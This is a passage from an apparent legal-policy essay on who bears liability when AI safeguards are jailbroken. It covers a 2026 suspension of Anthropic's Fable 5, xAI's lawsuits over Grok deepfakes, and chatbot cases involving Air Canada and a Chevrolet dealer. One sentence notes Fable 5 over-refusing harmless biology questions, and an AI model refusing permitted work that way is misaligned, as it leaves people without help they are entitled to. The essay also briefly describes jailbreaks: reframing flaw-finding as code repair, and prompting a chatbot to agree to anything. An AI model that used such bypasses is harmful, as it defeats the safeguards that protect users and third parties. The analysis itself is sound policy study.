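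The academic has good arguments against a prosecution but much less protection from the company. If a cease-and-desist letter arrives, Park and Albert recommend stopping and consulting a lawyer, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation can refer researchers to one. Continuing after the letter may count as unauthorised access, as it did in *Power Ventures*. The Justice Department takes the same view if the person received and understood a clear written order. Emailing the prompt to colleagues is a risk for an academic at a public university, because outsiders can request those emails under open records laws.

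An anonymous poster doesn't need a safe harbour to share a chatbot's rude poem. Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons advice is different, because it makes it hard to claim that the research was designed to avoid harm. Park and Albert think the First Amendment often protects publishing code that illustrates a flaw, but that the risk grows the more specifically the code is meant for crime. A pseudonym makes the poster harder to find, but it isn't a legal defence. Reporting the flaw first under the same pseudonym, and keeping a dated copy of the report, would at least give the poster some evidence of good faith.

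## Who pays when a safeguard fails

The Amazon researchers who jailbroke Fable 5 didn't need a safe harbour. Nobody appears to have sued them or closed their accounts. The government acted against the model instead, so Anthropic and its customers bore the consequences.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the American and British governments and private firms had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned that somebody probably would eventually.

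The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws by presenting the task as repairing code. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the Trump administration learned of this partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. When Kahn wrote, it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it had first told Anthropic.

Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

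The government's reasoning is known mostly from secondhand reports. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials thought foreign adversaries could jailbreak the model if American researchers could. Kahn adds that Fable 5 had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same technique to look for weaknesses. Both points are fair, but they justify a restriction only if Fable 5 gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, and the directive left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities.

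Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that one narrow finding should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some limits on exporting AI, made much the same criticism.

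Anthropic had privately shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who thought there was nothing to fix. In her Luta Security post, she argued that the order would hold back defenders while attackers turned to foreign and freely downloadable models that American export controls can't reach. She had spent years helping to negotiate exemptions from an earlier export rule. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, restricted "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they accidentally covered ordinary flaw reporting.

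Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals had signed it by June 15. Most of them can't have read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of how serious the bypass was. Kahn also relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that consulting Moussouris had made matters worse because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". If so, Anthropic's attempt to get a second opinion may have contributed to the penalty.

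On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified shutting the model down.

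### What the suspension does to reporting

Anthropic lost its best models for nearly three weeks, and its customers lost whatever they had built on them and then got a stricter filter. Amazon probably lost some business too, since it sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, but its researchers bore none of these losses. Penalizing them for writing a report would have been wrong. But a developer watching this could reasonably conclude that reporting a minor flaw can do far more harm than the flaw itself.

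Such a developer might stop inviting outsiders to test its models, or make them sign stricter confidentiality agreements. Neither would have protected Anthropic, because Amazon could take its findings to the White House. A company that hears about a flaw first at least has time to test the claim and prepare a fix. This may be why Anthropic responded by seeking more reports: it opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

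Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. A researcher who reports one to the company should therefore expect officials to hear of it. That is reassuring if the company tends to ignore reports, but less so if officials tend to overreact. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". A smaller developer that couldn't survive three weeks without its main product might prefer not to learn about jailbreaks in it. The government could make this less likely by announcing in advance how serious a jailbreak has to be before it will act, perhaps using something like Anthropic's severity scale.

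### xAI sues a Grok user

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXSI, tried to make a user pay instead. On July 14, 2026, it sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) reports that xAI accused him of uploading ordinary photographs of adults and children and trying to turn them into sexual images. The company asked for damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok.

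If these allegations are true, Harwood has no claim to be a protester or a researcher. But the suit matters to other jailbreakers because xAI based it on its terms of service. According to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, the company called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and said that Harwood had "designed misleading prompts" to get past its safeguards. The suit was probably the first by an AI developer against a user over how they used its product, according to Tech Brew. By late November xAI had brought at least three such suits.

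xAI also wants Harwood to pay its costs if his victims sue the company. Its terms oblige users to cover any claim "in any way related to" their use of the service. OpenAI asks for this kind of promise, called an indemnity, only from organisations, whereas xAI asks for it from individuals too. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* found no sign that Harwood's victims had sued the company, so this part of the case may be premature. The clause may also cover less than xAI hopes. Texas courts generally don't let a company shift the cost of its own negligence to someone else unless the contract says so expressly, and the clause that xAI quotes in its complaint never mentions negligence.

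A user's first defence is that there was no contract. In August a federal judge in California, Beth Labson Freeman, ruled that xAI's terms did not bind Austin Skaggs, who had accused the company of sharing his Grok queries with third parties. According to the order, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, the sign-up page mentioned the terms in grey type at the very bottom, well away from the buttons, and the notice on the chat screen was no easier to see. Freeman therefore refused to move the case to Texas, which the terms would have required.

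Harwood could try the same argument, but a Texas court doesn't have to follow her, and he may have signed up on a different page. Freeman also distinguished cases in which users had admitted seeing the terms. That is a particular problem for jailbreakers, because someone who boasts online about breaking a chatbot's rules will struggle to persuade a judge that they didn't know about them. A company can avoid the argument by making users tick a box to accept the terms.

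xAI has used its terms against someone who says she was a victim. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in New York in January, saying that Grok had made sexual images of her without her consent. The company sued her in Texas for bringing her case in the wrong state, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In June a federal court in New York enforced the Texas clause, since she had conceded that she had seen the terms.

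### The suits against xAI

In a proposed class action in California, women whose photographs Grok had altered say that users hardly needed to bypass any safeguards. They say xAI did nothing to filter requests for sexual images of real people and offered a "spicy" option that encouraged them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, they also say xAI skipped the standard step of removing sexual and abusive material from its training data. By late September, a judge had refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*), and another ruling had let the women keep their names private.

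Three teenage girls brought a separate class action in March. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI lawsuits, reproduces part of their complaint, which relies on federal laws against child abuse images and sex trafficking as well as California law. In July two more plaintiffs joined. One is a minor whose stepfather allegedly chose Grok because it was less restrictive than its rivals and used it to make more than 7,000 abusive images from one photograph.

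The plaintiffs also added Stability AI as a defendant because it had released an image model for anyone to download. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) summarises the claim that this model lacked adequate safeguards and that other developers could remove the ones it had. A court may have to judge Stability AI differently from xAI, because Stability AI can't take back a model that people have downloaded and so has to take precautions before release.

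Since August 1, Minnesota has banned services that let people make sexual images of others without their consent, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and the Justice Department supported the request. The judge refused on September 4, Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports.

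On November 23 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed safeguards that were standard in the industry and misled the public in January about new limits. Virginia also says that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent", and that the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded jailbreak prompts.

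SpaceXSI answered that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Both sides could be partly right, because some users may have needed a jailbreak while others simply asked. But the company can't blame circumvention for an image that Grok produced on a plain request, and its defence is weaker if its safeguards left users little to circumvent.

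As of late November, no American court appears to have decided whether xAI is liable for what Grok's users made. Abroad, a court in Amsterdam imposed daily fines in March over Grok's image generation. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a case in the High Court in London on whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

### Air Canada and the one-dollar car

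A deployer can be liable for its chatbot even when nobody has jailbroken it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the chatbot also linked to a page on the site that said the airline gave no such discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

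In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to let a company deny responsibility for its own customer service.

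In December 2023, Chris Bakke persuaded the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with whatever a customer proposed. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted and called the offer legally binding. Bakke posted the exchange online, the dealer took the chatbot down, and no sale followed.

No court ruled on Bakke's deal, but he would almost certainly have lost. A contract needs an offer that a reasonable person would take seriously. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a federal court refused to make Pepsi hand over a fighter jet that it had jokingly offered for soft drink points in a television advertisement. Bakke had a weaker case because he had told the chatbot to agree with him, so he knew that its acceptance meant nothing.

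Moffatt won because he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, which a jailbreaker normally can't claim. This gives deployers a good defence against the person who typed the prompt, but not against other customers. If an attacker planted text that made the dealer's chatbot quote false prices to everyone, a buyer who knew nothing of the attack could argue, like Moffatt, that the dealer should be responsible for its own website. The risk also grows when an assistant can carry out transactions. If the dealer had let its chatbot take payment and transfer ownership, the dealer would have had to go to court to get the car back.

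### The risk to each party

The table shows who might bring a claim against each party and how great that risk is in practice. It describes American law, which varies by state.

| Party | Likely claims | Main defences | Practical exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Breach of terms, indemnity, prosecution if the output is itself illegal | No fair notice of the terms, no measurable loss | A closed account for a prank, prison for abuse |
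| Researcher | Breach of terms, a CFAA claim | Permission, good faith, no measurable loss | A closed account and legal fees |
| Publisher or toolmaker | Helping other people break the law or the company's terms | Free speech, no intent to assist a crime | Low for a description, high for a paid service |
| Deployer | Misrepresentation, negligence, breach of consumer law | The customer knew the reply wasn't genuine, or the developer was at fault | Refunds and bad publicity, more if the assistant can act |
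| Developer | Unsafe design, negligence, misleading claims about safety, government orders | The user's misuse, reasonable safeguards | The largest sums, and possibly loss of the product |

The worst legal risk for a user comes mainly from what they generate rather than from jailbreaking. Making sexual images of a child is far more serious than getting a rude poem, and it can be a crime whether or not the user had to bypass a safeguard. xAI says that its reports to the authorities in 2026 had led to at least 244 arrests by July.

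Companies also have reason to be careful about suing researchers and publishers. When X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for collecting posts in breach of its terms, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported the researchers, reports that the judge saw the suit as an attempt to punish them for criticising X. A developer that sued over an embarrassing jailbreak and claimed lost customers as damages could expect the same objection.

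A deployer that has to compensate a customer may try to recover the money from the developer. Its success depends mostly on their contract, and a shop that buys access to a large developer's model usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. The shop may therefore pay for a failure that only the developer could have fixed. It can limit its losses by requiring a person's approval before the assistant makes promises or spends money.

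Developers are the obvious defendants because victims can find them and they can pay. A developer's main defence is that the user caused the harm by misusing the product, but in ordinary product liability cases this defence is weak if the maker could foresee the misuse. Every large developer now forbids jailbreaking in its terms and acknowledges that some jailbreaks will succeed, so developers can't easily claim that a jailbreak was unforeseeable. A developer could also try Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Courts haven't settled whether it covers content generated by the company's own model.

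### The person who chose the harm, or the one who could prevent it

The argument over Grok is about which of two principles to follow. On one view, the person who chose the harm should be held responsible for it. A man who makes abusive images of a child knows what he is doing, and it would be perverse to let him share the blame with the company that told him not to. This principle also protects other users, because a company that isn't liable for its worst users has less reason to restrict the rest.

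Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long held that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do. He still objected to the suit against Harwood, because Musk had publicly joked about using Grok to put people in bikinis and the company had made the abuse easy. This makes it hard for the company to blame the user alone.

The principle also often leaves victims without compensation. The stepfather in the teenagers' case may go to prison, but he probably can't compensate anyone for 7,000 images. The sellers of a criminal chatbot may never be identified.

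The other view comes from the economics of accidents, particularly the work of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. It places the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply, because that party will then take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Virginia's case against Grok fits this view well. The state argues that most major developers had already designed their products not to make sexualised images, which suggests that the precaution was affordable. Few people have a legitimate need for a realistic sexual image of a stranger, so blocking such requests has little effect on other users.

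The same reasoning leads to a different answer for Fable 5. If Moussouris is right that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, prevention had serious drawbacks, and many of them would have fallen on defenders. No one is known to have used the technique in an attack, so there was no wrongdoer to blame either. Neither principle supports making Anthropic and its customers bear the losses from a three-week shutdown. The government could defend the order only as a precaution while it found out how serious the report was, and a shorter or narrower restriction might have served that purpose.

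If the developer, as the cheapest avoider, must pay for every harmful answer but loses little when it refuses a harmless question, it will refuse too much. Fable 5 refused too many of biologists' harmless questions even without a lawsuit. Courts can limit this problem by making the developer pay for a successful jailbreak only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. They should give the most weight to what the developer did after learning of a flaw, because by then it knew exactly what to prevent.

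The two principles can also work together. A developer that failed to take a cheap precaution could compensate the victim, then recover a share from the user who intended the harm. An indemnity limited to the user's share could be a fair way to do this. xAI's clause is much broader. Read literally, it would make customers pay for the company's failures as well as their own.

### When a record of a flaw becomes evidence

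If liability depends on what a company knew, its files become evidence, which may be why some reports go unanswered, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested. An American plaintiff can generally demand relevant internal documents, and an email that warned of a jailbreak months before somebody used it would be very damaging, so a company's lawyers might well prefer that nobody put such warnings in writing.

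Ignorance is a poor defence, though. Virginia is relying partly on jailbreak prompts that users shared publicly, which a company could hardly claim not to have seen. Deleting records once a lawsuit is likely can bring separate penalties, and a company without records can't show that it acted responsibly. xAI told the court in Harwood's case that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026. Those figures are its best evidence that it enforces its rules, but the people suing it can use them to show that it knew how widespread the abuse was.

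Records also help to prevent harm. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, though it says the rule has put it at some disadvantage with customers. Keeping less data would better protect users' privacy but make attacks harder to trace.

Under the US federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent, so a developer needn't leave a flaw unfixed for fear of looking guilty. But the rule doesn't cover warnings the company received before the injury, which are the records lawyers fear most.

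In 2005 Congress made the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations confidential, and mostly kept them out of lawsuits, so that doctors would discuss their mistakes. The patient's own medical records stayed available to the patient's lawyers. A comparable law for AI could protect a developer's analysis of a jailbreak if the developer shared it with an independent body, such as the clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The original report, its date and the date of the repair should remain available to the courts. Otherwise a company could hide an ignored warning by forwarding it to that body, and the person harmed could not prove that anyone had known about the jailbreak.
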